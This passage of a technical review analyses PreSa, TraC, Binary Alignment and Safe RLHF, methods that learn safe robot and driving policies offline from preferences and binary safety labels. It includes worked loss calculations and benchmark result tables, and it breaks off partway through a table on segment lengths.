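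$$w(y)\left[1-S(y\,u(\sigma))\right]$$

where w(y) is the weight of the class. In Gong and colleagues' own method, PreSa, "good" means safe and a separate loss handles the preferences.

Suppose the policy makes each of the 64 actions in a segment 5% more probable than the reference policy does. With β = 1, the score is 64 × log 1.05, about 3.12. If the average score is 1.12, then u = 2 and S(u) = 0.88. The unweighted loss is 0.12 if the segment is labeled good and 0.88 if it is labeled bad.

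The slope of the sigmoid determines how strongly a segment affects training. It is 0.25 at u = 0 and less than 0.01 at u = 5 or u = −5. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this partly an advantage, because an example with a good label and a very low score may be mislabelled, and it has almost no effect. But correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn can also have almost no effect. Long segments easily reach scores where the slope is this small, since raising each action's probability by 8% moves the score of a 64-step segment by almost 5.

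Gong and colleagues set the class weights through a ratio η:

$$\frac{\lambda_s n_s}{\lambda_u n_u}=\eta$$

where n_s and n_u are the numbers of safe and unsafe segments. They use η = 0.1 in BulletGym and η = 2 in SafetyGym. On BallRun with a budget of 10, where 4,045 segments are safe and 15,955 are unsafe, η = 0.1 gives each safe segment 0.39 times the weight of an unsafe one. Together, the safe segments then have a tenth of the weight of the unsafe ones.

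### Which segments does Binary Alignment mark as good?

Gong and colleagues built a baseline called Binary Alignment to test the combined label. A segment gets +1 if it is safe and preferred to its partner, and −1 otherwise. Training uses only the loss above, with no separate preference loss.

Only one segment in each pair is preferred, so at most half the segments can get +1. Even in a dataset with no unsafe behaviour, half the segments would count as bad.

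The actual share depends on how often safe segments win their comparisons. On BallRun with a budget of 10, about 20% of the 20,000 segments are safe. If the pairing is random, the 10,000 pairs should divide roughly as follows:

| Pair | Number of pairs | +1 labels if unsafe segments always have more reward | +1 labels if reward is unrelated to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 409 | 409 | 409 |
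| One safe, one unsafe | 3,227 | 0 | 1,613 |
| Both unsafe | 6,364 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 409 | 2,022 |

If unsafe segments always earn more reward than safe ones, 3,636 of the 4,045 safe segments (90%) are labeled −1. If reward is unrelated to safety, half of them are. BallRun is probably closer to 90%, because higher speed increases both reward and cost there.

The label also depends on the partner. Suppose three pairs of clips show cars making progress towards the junction:

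| Clip | Partner | Label of the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, 5 metres | Safe, 0 metres | +1 |
| Safe, 40 metres | Unsafe, 45 metres | −1 |
| Safe, 50 metres | Safe, 30 metres | +1 |

The 5-metre crawl gets the same label as the best clip, and the safe 40-metre clip gets the same label as a crash. CPL would use the 5-metre clip only to learn that 5 metres is better than 0. Binary Alignment discards the other clip in the pair after assigning the label and compares the remaining clip's score with the average over all segments, so it treats a relative judgement as an absolute one.

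The labels still carry some information about quality. A safe segment that beats 70% of all segments on reward has a 70% chance of getting +1, so among many similar segments the better ones get +1 more often. But this helps little when unsafe segments have most of the high rewards. In the extreme BallRun case, the best safe segment gets +1 only if its partner is also safe, about 20% of the time, and the worst safe segment never gets +1. The learner has to distinguish the best safe behaviour from the worst by the difference between 20% and 0%, with one label per segment.

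A larger budget reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a budget of 40, BallRun has 8,010 safe segments, and about 80% of them would still be labeled −1 if unsafe segments always ranked above safe ones.

### Low return without reliable safety

The table compares Binary Alignment with behavior cloning trained on the segments labelled safe. This baseline uses the same safety labels but ignores the preferences. Each entry gives normalised reward / normalised cost.

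| Method | SafetyGym | BulletGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Alignment | 0.03 / 1.22 | 0.23 / 1.27 | about 0 / 0.09 | 28 of 38 |
| Cloning safe segments | 0.38 / 1.34 | 0.53 / 2.11 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 21 of 38 |

Binary Alignment stayed within budget on more tasks, but its return was extremely low. Its normalised reward was negative on at least 17 of the 38 tasks. Its BulletGym average was higher, at 0.23, mainly because of CarRun, where it scored 0.94 and cloning the whole dataset scored 0.97. Without CarRun, the average is 0.13.

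Binary Alignment stayed within the cost budget on all nine MetaDrive tasks, but its average cost exceeded the budget in both other task groups. Gong and colleagues' description of it as achieving low costs with very low rewards is therefore true of MetaDrive but not in general. It scored a reward of −0.24 and a cost of 8.30 on PointCircle2, and a reward of −0.32 and a cost of 4.71 on CarCircle1. Both policies earned less reward than any recorded trajectory while incurring several times the permitted cost.

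Whether a useless policy is safe seems to depend on the task. On four of the five velocity tasks, Binary Alignment had a reward between −0.06 and 0.05 and no cost, presumably because a robot that hardly moves can't break a speed limit. In the BulletGym circle tasks, wandering out of the safe region is both useless and unsafe. On DroneCircle, Binary Alignment had a reward of −0.23 and a cost of 1.59.

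These results come from the full preprint. The conference proceedings version, Gong and colleagues' three-page extended abstract, doesn't mention Binary Alignment.

### Where the return goes

Safe segments with low rewards can get +1 because they are slightly better than their partners, as with the 5-metre crawl. Gong and colleagues attribute the low return to these segments, but this can't be the whole explanation. A segment with a high reward is more likely to win its comparison, so the segments with +1 should on average be at least as good as the safe segments as a group. Imitating them should therefore give at least roughly the same return as cloning all the safe segments, but Binary Alignment's return was far lower in all three groups of environments.

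The −1 labels are a more likely cause, though this is inferred from the loss and Gong and colleagues did not test it. A +1 label trains the policy towards a recorded action, while a −1 label trains it away from one without indicating what to do instead. If the recorded driver braked gently and the clip has a bad label, the policy can lower the clip's score by braking hard, accelerating or swerving, even if none of these actions appears in the data.

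Since the log-probability of an action here is minus its squared distance from the predicted one, the log ratio at each step is

$$\left|\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)-a\right|^2-\left|\pi(s)-a\right|^2$$

where π(s) and π_ref(s) are the predicted actions. Suppose the recorded braking was 0.3 and the reference policy predicts 0.2. The highest possible value is 0.01, which the learned policy reaches by predicting exactly 0.3. If it predicts −0.7 instead, the value is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. There is little to gain from moving towards an action that the reference policy already predicts well, but the score can fall a long way when the policy moves off.

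Using the average score as the reference point does little to stop the policy from fitting good segments much worse than the reference policy did. Suppose 20% of segments have good labels and a score of −10, while the rest have bad labels and a score of −20. The average is −18, so u, the score minus the average, is 8 for the good segments and −2 for the bad ones. The unweighted loss is then almost zero for the good segments and 0.12 for the bad ones. KTO's own estimate of the reference point can't fall below zero, so it would give the good segments u = −10 and a loss of almost 1.

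Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the scores of desirable and undesirable examples can both fall when the learning rate is too high. Binary Alignment makes this more likely because it labels many safe segments −1 even though they resemble segments labeled +1. Lowering the scores of the −1 segments will also lower the scores of the similar +1 segments. If a good segment's score falls far enough below the average, it reaches the flat part of the sigmoid, where its +1 label can do little to correct the policy.

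KTO still worked after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples, which left the learner with less information. Binary Alignment instead marks some good examples as bad, which trains the policy to avoid them.

### Better scores with worse labels

One result makes the collapse harder to explain. Gong and colleagues flipped some of the safety labels at random to imitate mistakes by labellers, then derived the combined labels from the altered ones. Binary Alignment often did better:

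| Task | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.31 / 4.79 | 0.20 / 0.04 | 0.20 / 0.03 | 0.20 / 0.13 |
| BallCircle | 0.06 / 0.24 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.16 / 0.07 |
| DroneRun | 0.11 / 0.17 | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.31 | 0.26 / 0.32 |
| DroneCircle | −0.23 / 1.59 | 0.51 / 1.33 | 0.53 / 1.37 | 0.54 / 1.49 |

On DroneCircle, flipping 10% of the safety labels raised the reward from −0.23 to 0.51. On BallRun, the same change reduced the cost from almost five times the budget to nearly zero. Flipping more labels made little further difference. Gong and colleagues don't comment on this.

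One possible reason is that flipping creates more +1 labels. DroneCircle has 4,625 safe segments with a budget of 10. If unsafe segments always had higher rewards than safe ones, the correct labels would give +1 to about 535 segments. Flipping 10% of the safety labels would raise this to about 1,430, with two-thirds of them on unsafe segments that had high rewards. Imitating these unsafe segments could raise the return.

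But this doesn't explain why the cost on BallRun fell so sharply, or the results of a second test, in which Gong and colleagues flipped preferences instead. Under the same assumption, flipping 10% of the preferences on DroneCircle would raise the number of +1 labels from 535 to about 890, all of them on safe segments. That should help at least as much, yet the reward stayed at −0.25, and it was −0.26 and −0.25 with 20% and 30% flipped.

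A second possibility is that training with the correct labels was unstable, and a small change in the labels happened to produce a better policy. Different settings between the experiments might also be responsible. In either case, the information lost in a combined label can't fully explain Binary Alignment's very low scores, since labels with less correct information gave a reward of 0.51 on the same task. The label-counting argument shows why the method is likely to have trouble, but the size of the loss in these experiments is much less certain.

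### TraC ranks trajectories before labelling them

A learner can also use a single good-or-bad label without losing most of its return. Contrastive Trajectory Classification (TraC), from Gong and colleagues' trajectory-classification paper, assigns the label in a different way:

1. Divide the recorded trajectories into safe and unsafe ones by comparing their true total cost with the budget.
2. Rank the safe trajectories by true return.
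3. Mark the top x% of them desirable.
4. Mark the bottom y% undesirable, along with all the unsafe trajectories.

The safe trajectories in between have no label, and training doesn't use them. The percentages are x = 50 and y = 0 in BulletGym, x = 25 and y = 0 in MetaDrive, and x = 50 and y = 50 in SafetyGym. No safe trajectory gets a bad label in BulletGym or MetaDrive, because y = 0 in both.

The BulletGym rule would mark about 2,022 of the 4,045 safe BallRun segments from earlier as desirable and leave the other half unlabelled. If reward is unrelated to safety, Binary Alignment also gives +1 to about 2,022 of them, but its choice depends on chance in the pairing as well as on quality, and it marks the other half as bad.

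TraC also adds weights within the two classes. For a desirable trajectory with return v, the weight is

$$w=\delta+(1-\delta)\,\frac{v-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}$$

where v_min and v_max are the lowest and highest recorded returns. With the setting δ = 0.7, a trajectory with the highest return has weight 1, and one halfway between the extremes has weight 0.85. Among undesirable safe trajectories, the weights run the other way, so the worst ones count most. Every unsafe trajectory has weight 1.

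The score is again the sum of log ratios, but the loss has no moving reference point. With y = 1 for a desirable trajectory and y = 0 for an undesirable one, TraC minimises the average of

$$-\lambda_d\,w\,y\log S(\psi)-\lambda_u\,w\,(1-y)\log\left[1-S(\psi)\right]$$

This is the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, except that the policy itself determines the score. A score of zero gives S = 0.5, so a desirable trajectory has to become more probable than under the reference policy. The logarithms also make badly misclassified trajectories matter more. If a desirable trajectory has a score of −5, this loss has a slope of 0.993 before weighting. Binary Alignment's loss has a slope of 0.0066 at u = −5, about 150 times smaller.

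These choices aren't obviously better in general. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's sigmoid loss with a logarithmic one, the mathematics score fell by 11 points. Removing the reference point lowered it by 4 points.

TraC's average reward / cost was 0.40 / 0.92 in SafetyGym, 0.61 / 0.52 in BulletGym and 0.53 / 0.55 in MetaDrive, and it stayed within budget on 34 of the 38 tasks. The results for individual BulletGym tasks give an average cost of 0.55 rather than 0.52. TraC's reward was higher than BC-Safe's in all three groups, with the largest difference in MetaDrive, where BC-Safe's reward was 0.18. The four tasks where TraC went over budget were all in SafetyGym, and they included the swimmer (0.55 / 3.21) and cheetah velocity (0.96 / 2.50) tasks.

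In SafetyGym, TraC marks half the safe trajectories as bad, but its average return there was far above Binary Alignment's 0.03. Bad labels on safe trajectories may therefore do limited harm when they fall on the worse half.

The contrast is only suggestive, because TraC uses the true returns and costs and Binary Alignment doesn't. TraC can rank all safe trajectories against one another, while a pairwise preference ranks only two segments. TraC also has a different loss and weights, and it uses full trajectories in BulletGym and segments much longer than 64 steps in SafetyGym. Gong and colleagues didn't test Binary Alignment with TraC's labels or TraC with Binary Alignment's, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

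### What TraC's ablations add

Gong and colleagues trained TraC on three tasks using only desirable trajectories, only undesirable ones, or both. With only undesirable trajectories, the policies had very low returns, and on AntCircle the cost was also very high. With only desirable ones, returns were high and costs were fairly low. Using both gave the best results. This supports the idea that bad labels can move a policy away from recorded behaviour without giving it anything useful to do instead, although Binary Alignment also had some good labels.

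Another experiment varied y, the share of safe trajectories marked undesirable. On AntCircle, the cost was lowest when y was zero. On a MetaDrive task with a medium road and medium traffic, raising y lowered both return and cost, so marking the slowest safe trajectories as undesirable made the policy more cautious instead of faster.

The policy's starting point mattered far more. TraC normally starts training from the reference policy, the clone of the whole dataset. Gong and colleagues tested two changes on the eight BulletGym tasks:

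| Version | Average | DroneCircle | AntCircle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraC | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.47 / 0.98 |
| No pretrained reference policy | 0.12 / 2.71 | −0.27 / 1.79 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Uniform reference policy | 0.61 / 0.99 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 4.73 |

A uniform reference policy gives every action the same probability. Almost all of its extra cost came from AntCircle, and the average cost on the other seven tasks was 0.45 with either reference policy. This suggests that the learned policy still started from the clone, and that starting close to the data mattered more than the exact reference probabilities in the loss.

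On DroneCircle, the result without pretraining (−0.27 / 1.79) is close to Binary Alignment's (−0.23 / 1.59). Binary Alignment started from a clone, so its policy may have moved far from the data during training. Similar scores don't prove similar behaviour, but they are what one would expect if the −1 labels had pushed the policy away from the data.

### Which way does η run?

TraC defines its own class-weight ratio, η, as λ_d N_d/(λ_u N_u), where N_d and N_u are the numbers of desirable and undesirable trajectories. By this definition, a higher η gives desirable trajectories more weight. Gong and colleagues contradict this in discussing their experiments, where they say that a higher η *reduces* the weight on desirable trajectories.

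Raising η from 0.25 to 2 lowered the reward from 0.21 to 0.14 on CarPush1 and from 0.74 to 0.66 on the MetaDrive task above. If more weight on desirable trajectories raises the return, as Gong and colleagues assume, these results fit their explanation but not their definition.

The segment-level loss may have the same problem. Gong and colleagues tested its weights within PreSa, and the DroneCircle reward was 0.54 at η = 0.1, 0.38 at 0.5, 0.25 at 1 and −0.26 at 5. They also tried giving every segment the same weight, which by the printed definition is equivalent to setting η to n_s/n_u, a value between 0.30 and 0.40 on DroneCircle, depending on the budget. The reward should then have been between 0.38 and 0.54, but it was −0.24. If η is really the weight of the unsafe segments divided by that of the safe ones, equal weights correspond to η between 2.5 and 3.3, and a reward of −0.24 is much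 less surprising.

On this reading, PreSa's return on DroneCircle collapsed when the bad labels had too much weight, which fits the explanation given above for Binary Alignment. But Gong and colleagues list no separate weights for Binary Alignment. If it used PreSa's setting of 0.1 in BulletGym, its good labels would have had ten times the total weight of its bad ones, so too much weight on the bad labels couldn't explain its low return there.

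## Does separating reward feedback from safety feedback help?

People can judge task performance and safety separately rather than give one overall label, and the learner can use the two kinds of answers for different purposes. The idea comes from work on language models, where a model that refuses every request avoids harm but fails at its task, like a car that never pulls out at a junction.

### Safe RLHF

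*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combines safe reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences. One of its examples is the question of how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. If labellers can express only one overall preference, they have to decide how much harm to accept for a more helpful answer.

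Dai and colleagues therefore asked labellers about safety and helpfulness separately. Labellers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The scheme follows *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset in which helpfulness scores had no significant correlation with the safety labels. Reward and safety are often harder to separate in robot tasks, because going faster can raise both reward and safety cost.

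A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together:

$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log S\left(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\right)-\sum_{\text{responses}}\log S\left(h\,C(y)\right)$$

Here y₁ is the more harmful response of a pair, h is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, and S is the sigmoid. Suppose the model gives a harmful response a cost of 2 and a harmless one a cost of −1. It then assigns a probability of S(3) = 95% to the ranking, S(2) = 88% to the harmful label, and S(1) = 73% to the harmless label.

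Rankings depend only on differences in cost, so on their own they would leave the cost model with the undetectable constant described earlier. The safety labels remove this constant by placing the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero. Training needs that fixed boundary because it maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost, plus an adjustable margin, at or below zero. As in BCQ-Lag, a Lagrange multiplier sets how heavily cost is penalised relative to reward.

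The share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of training, each with newly collected labels. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original.

To test the separation, Dai and colleagues had people relabel the first round's responses with a single overall preference. Labellers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when the two were labelled separately. Chance agreement is 50%, so the difference is larger than it looks. A model trained on the single preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. The single label mainly hurt safety here, whereas Binary Alignment's combined label mainly hurt return.

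Dai and colleagues also tried subtracting the cost from the reward at seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none did as well as the adjustable multiplier. When they used a safety classifier's output as the cost, without the harmlessness rankings, harmlessness improved much less. Yes-or-no safety labels may therefore be a weak signal on their own. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also combines safety comparisons with binary labels to infer a cost function.

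Safe RLHF limits only the average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces that limit with one that has a formal guarantee. Another successor, SafeDPO, solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). PreSa does something similar for robots and cars.

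### How PreSa works

Gong and colleagues argue that errors in fitted rewards and costs build up over the hundreds of consecutive decisions a driving policy makes. Their method, PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment), therefore trains the policy directly on task preferences and binary safety labels, without a reward or cost model. It doesn't need rankings of which segment is safer.

Training goes as follows:

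1. Start the learned policy from the reference policy π_ref.
2. Compute the CPL loss on the task preferences. This is the objective to minimise.
3. Compute u(σ), each segment's score minus the average score, as in the previous section.
4. Treat p(σ) = S(y u(σ)) as the probability that the policy classifies the segment correctly, where y is the safety label.
5. Minimise the preference loss subject to the average of p being at least δ.

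With δ = 0.95, the value used in BulletGym, a safe segment that just reaches the required level scores 2.94 above the average, and an unsafe one scores 2.94 below it. In SafetyGym, δ is 0.9.

A Lagrange multiplier ν enforces the constraint. Including the class weights w(y) from the previous section, the full problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\nu\ge 0}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}(\pi)+\nu\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[w(y)\left(\delta-p(\sigma)\right)\right]$$

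Like λ in the Lagrangian methods, ν changes during training. It grows while the weighted average of p is below δ and shrinks when that average is above δ.

This can go wrong if the constraint can't be met, for instance because safe and unsafe segments contain nearly the same actions. The multiplier ν then keeps growing. In BulletGym its learning rate is 0.005, so if the average stayed at 0.85, ν would reach 35 after 70,000 plain gradient steps (ignoring class weights). By then the safety labels would probably outweigh the preferences almost completely.

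### What the constraint doesn't guarantee

Gong and colleagues define acceptable policies as those that classify every segment correctly with probability at least δ, but their algorithm only requires the average probability across segments to be at least δ. With 20,000 equally weighted segments and δ = 0.95, a policy could be completely wrong about 1,000 segments and still meet this requirement if it classified the rest correctly with certainty.

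The class weights loosen the constraint further. At the BulletGym setting of η = 0.1, the safe segments have only 9% of the weight, so the constraint would permit the policy to misclassify 55% of them completely. If η has the opposite effect, as the results in the previous section suggest, this applies to the unsafe segments instead.

The constraint also contains no cost term, and the budget κ affects training only by determining which segments count as safe. As with Binary Alignment's −1 labels, the policy may replace the recorded unsafe actions with others that are just as dangerous.

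A theorem in the same paper concerns how well the classification carries over to new segments. Let F̂ be the average of p over N labelled segments, and let F be its average over the whole distribution they came from. With probability at least 1 − τ,

$$|F-\hat F|\le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_N+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}$$

where ℜ_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily this type of policy can fit random labels. For 20,000 independent segments and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.01. With 200 segments it is about 0.1. The other term depends on the network and could be much larger.

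Gong and colleagues' theorem bounds classification errors on new segments from the same recordings. It doesn't support their conclusion that a policy which looks safe on the data will, with high confidence, remain safe when deployed, because a deployed policy reaches different states. If no recorded car entered the junction at 60 km/h, the bound is equally tight for a policy that brakes at that speed and one that doesn't. Even within the recordings, the theorem doesn't limit costs.

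### Results on all 38 tasks

The paper's main table covers only 17 selected tasks. PreSa stays within budget on 14 of them, about the same share as on the full set, so the selection doesn't exaggerate how often PreSa is safe. But it does make the average cost look lower, because it leaves out the four tasks where PreSa's cost is highest. In SafetyGym, the average cost is 0.78 on the selected tasks and 1.23 on all 21.

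The table below covers all 38 tasks. As before, entries are normalised reward / normalised cost, averaged over three budgets.

| Method | Learns from | SafetyGym | BulletGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | Preferences, safety labels | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 31 |
| Binary Alignment | Combined labels | 0.03 / 1.22 | 0.23 / 1.27 | about 0 / 0.09 | 28 |
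| BC-Safe-Seg | Safety labels | 0.38 / 1.34 | 0.53 / 2.11 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 21 |
| Safe-RLHF (CDT) | Reward and cost models fitted to labels | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 12 |
| BC-Safe | True total costs | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| CDT | True rewards and costs | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| TraC | True returns and total costs | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 34 |

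BC-Safe-Seg is the policy from the previous section that clones safe segments. Safe-RLHF (CDT) follows Dai and colleagues in fitting a reward model and a cost model, then trains CDT on the two models' estimates. The count of 12 for Safe-RLHF (CDT) includes one task with a printed cost of exactly 1.0.

PreSa stays within budget on more tasks than any other label-only method, and it gets much more reward than Binary Alignment in all three groups. Both use the same preferences and safety labels, so this is evidence for keeping the two kinds of feedback separate. The comparison somewhat favors separation, though, because Binary Alignment forms its combined label crudely and has no preference loss.

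Compared with BC-Safe-Seg, PreSa achieves higher return in MetaDrive and is safe on more tasks in the other two groups. In MetaDrive, both methods are safe on all nine tasks, but PreSa earns 0.32 and BC-Safe-Seg only 0.10. In the other two groups, PreSa is safe on 22 of 29 tasks and BC-Safe-Seg on 12. On the ten of these where both are safe, BC-Safe-Seg earns slightly more, 0.39 to 0.36. PreSa's gains come from its two additions, preferences and the use of unsafe segments as bad examples, but this comparison can't separate their effects.

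On five tasks, PreSa had lower reward and higher cost than BC-Safe-Seg, which clones safe segments. The gap was wide on two of them. For the hopper, BC-Safe-Seg had a reward of 0.64 and a cost of 0.64, while PreSa had 0.42 and 5.89. For the cheetah, BC-Safe-Seg had a reward of 0.92 and a cost of 0.54, while PreSa had 0.71 and 4.11. Preferences for faster segments could explain PreSa's higher cost but are unlikely to explain its lower reward.

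### Do the labels match true rewards and costs?

According to its abstract, PreSa outperforms offline safe methods that have access to the true rewards and costs. In the results of the shorter conference paper, Gong and colleagues claim more narrowly that PreSa "matches or exceeds" those methods on safety.

The narrower claim holds for the baselines in the paper. PreSa is safe on as many tasks as BC-Safe and on ten more than CDT. But BC-Safe ignores rewards and needs only one yes-or-no label per trajectory, so matching it doesn't show that preferences can replace the true rewards. On the 26 tasks where PreSa and BC-Safe both stay within budget, each averages a reward of 0.32. PreSa does better than BC-Safe in MetaDrive and worse in BulletGym.

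CDT, which does use the rewards, gets a higher return than PreSa on 15 of the 18 tasks where both stay within budget, averaging 0.48 to PreSa's 0.36 across the 18. In SafetyGym, PreSa also has a higher average cost than BC-Safe.

The claim looks weaker still once TraC is included. The same three researchers had already published it, with the same benchmark and evaluation procedure, but left it out of the PreSa comparison. Gong and colleagues report higher rewards for TraC in all three groups and three more tasks within budget. The individual BulletGym results show where PreSa falls behind:

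| Task | PreSa | TraC |
|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.27 / 0.47 |
| CarRun | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
| DroneRun | 0.16 / 0.33 | 0.55 / 0.01 |
| AntRun | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.63 |
| BallCircle | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| CarCircle | 0.08 / 0.91 | 0.64 / 0.76 |
| DroneCircle | 0.54 / 0.72 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| AntCircle | 0.55 / 3.78 | 0.47 / 0.98 |

PreSa is clearly over-cautious on BallCircle, where it uses 3% of its budget and earns a third of the reward that TraC earns while staying safe. On CarCircle and DroneRun, PreSa earns far less while incurring more cost, so its policies there are simply worse. BCRL, Brahmanage and Kumar's method that tracks the remaining budget, was safe on all 38 tasks and earned more than PreSa in every group.

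The CDT results come closest to measuring what is lost by learning from labels, because the same algorithm is tested with true values and with values fitted to labels. Switching to fitted values lowers its reward by 0.22 in SafetyGym, 0.09 in BulletGym and 0.05 in MetaDrive, and reduces the number of safe tasks from 21 to 12. Using fitted models evidently reduces both safety and return, which supports Gong and colleagues' reason for avoiding them.

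The cost model in this baseline apparently also used rankings of which segment was safer, because a separate test removed them and kept only the binary labels. On DroneCircle, removing the rankings left reward at 0.61 but raised cost from 0.87 to 1.19, which made the policy unsafe. On BallRun, reward fell from 0.35 to 0.31 and cost fell from 1.65 to 1.52, so the rankings had not improved safety on that task.

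Cloning is safe on 31 tasks when it uses whole trajectories, but on 21 when it uses segments. If a car races towards the junction for 64 steps and crashes during the next 64, the run-up counts as a safe segment, so BC-Safe-Seg copies it, while BC-Safe discards the entire trajectory. In a separate study with stricter budgets, Haroon and Fleming found a larger gap, with BC-Safe safe on 12 of 15 tasks and BC-Safe-Seg on 2. They did not test PreSa, which uses the same kind of segment labels. In Gong and colleagues' results for those 15 tasks, BC-Safe is safe on 13, PreSa on 10 and BC-Safe-Seg on 6.

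### What moves the trade-off

The required level of correct classification, δ, works as a safety control. These are the BulletGym results of Gong and colleagues for five values:

| δ | BallRun | DroneCircle | Average of 8 tasks | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.35 / 1.94 | 0.60 / 2.21 | 0.51 / 2.54 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 0.22 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 1.83 | 0.47 / 2.00 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.56 / 1.43 | 0.47 / 1.88 | 3 |
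| 0.85 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.54 / 1.13 | 0.46 / 1.68 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.54 / 0.72 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 7 |

Raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cuts the average cost by two-thirds and the reward by a fifth. The best δ varies by task. BallRun is already safe at 0.65, so a higher value only makes the policy more cautious, but DroneCircle needs 0.95. AntCircle's cost is at least 3.78 at every setting.

No formula converts a cost budget into a value of δ, and changing the budget can have little effect. On DroneCircle at δ = 0.95, PreSa's costs under budgets of 10, 20 and 40 are about 13, 11 and 12, and its reward is 0.53 or 0.54 each time. Raising the budget from 10 to 40 changes the safety labels of only about 1,100 of the 20,000 segments, so PreSa learns much the same policy.

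In BulletGym, the published combination of PreSa's other settings was the only one tested that had an average cost below 1, although Gong and colleagues describe the method as robust to these settings. They changed one setting at a time, trying three other values each for α, β and η, and four for δ. With these changes, average costs ranged from 1.19 to 2.83, and between one and five tasks stayed within budget, compared with seven for the published combination. DroneRun and AntCircle account for much of the excess. Gong and colleagues measured these costs by running the policies, so someone with only recordings would have trouble finding the right values. They list settings for SafetyGym and BulletGym but not for MetaDrive, where PreSa was safe on every task.

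The class weights matter most. Giving every segment the same weight lowered the average reward on four BulletGym tasks from 0.28 to 0.02 and raised the average cost from 0.29 to 3.72. Gong and colleagues attribute this to unequal numbers of safe and unsafe segments. But the weights must do more than correct an imbalance, because the cost also rose from 0.33 to 4.28 on DroneRun, where the numbers are fairly close (11,551 safe and 8,449 unsafe at a budget of 10).

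Part of PreSa's caution comes from comparing each segment's score with the average. Without this reference point, the BulletGym average was 0.53 / 1.93, so the policies earned more reward but were usually unsafe. But on two tasks, removing it raised the reward and kept the policy within the budget. BallCircle went from 0.22 / 0.03 to 0.39 / 0.67, and CarCircle from 0.08 / 0.91 to 0.46 / 0.96. The labels for these tasks evidently contained enough information to learn a safe policy with a higher return.

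### What the preferences contribute

In one experiment, Gong and colleagues dropped every pair whose preferred segment was unsafe. On BulletGym, average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and average safety cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. The dropped pairs are useful because they still show which actions do the task well. If two cars both hit the kerb and one is faster, the faster car's segment may contain better steering and acceleration.

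Dropping these pairs also undoes much of the separation between reward and safety feedback. In every remaining pair, the preferred segment is safe, so an unsafe segment can only be the rejected one. The preference loss therefore pushes the policy away from unsafe segments, as the safety loss does. The remaining pairs are exactly those in which Binary Alignment labels one segment good. On DroneCircle, PreSa's result was −0.26 / 0.03 with only these pairs, compared with 0.54 / 0.72 with all the pairs.

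A shortage of data probably isn't the explanation. For BallRun at a budget of 10, the estimates in the previous section imply that between about 400 and 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs would remain. PreSa did much better with a similar number of unfiltered pairs:

| Pairs | Average of 8 BulletGym tasks | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 / 2.01 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.43 / 1.09 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 0.42 / 0.84 | 7 |
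| 5,000 | 0.41 / 0.96 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 7 |

This result is some of the strongest evidence that task preferences should not depend on safety. The evidence would be stronger if Gong and colleagues had said whether they still trained on the dropped pairs' safety labels.

The table also shows that using a hundred times as many pairs reduced cost but didn't increase the average reward. Reward rose from 0.28 to 0.54 on DroneCircle but fell from 0.26 to 0.08 on CarCircle. More pairs mean more preferences, more safety labels and more segments to clone, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them. Still, it suggests that collecting more labels of the same kind would not fix PreSa's low return.

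Flipping preferences at random gives a more direct indication of how much PreSa learns from them. With 30% flipped, its reward fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on DroneCircle but stayed at about 0.2 on BallRun. PreSa evidently learned a lot from the preferences on DroneCircle. The BallRun result provides little evidence either way, because most of the labels were still correct and a learner can recover the right ranking from a majority.

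### Longer segments

The theory in the section on segment labels predicts trouble with long segments, either because harmless steps look unsafe or because binary labels stop distinguishing good behaviour from better. Gong and colleagues tried lengths of 32, 64 and 128 steps in BulletGym. They have no 128-step result for BallRun, so the averages here cover the other seven tasks:

| Steps per segment | Average reward / cost | DroneRun | DroneCircle |
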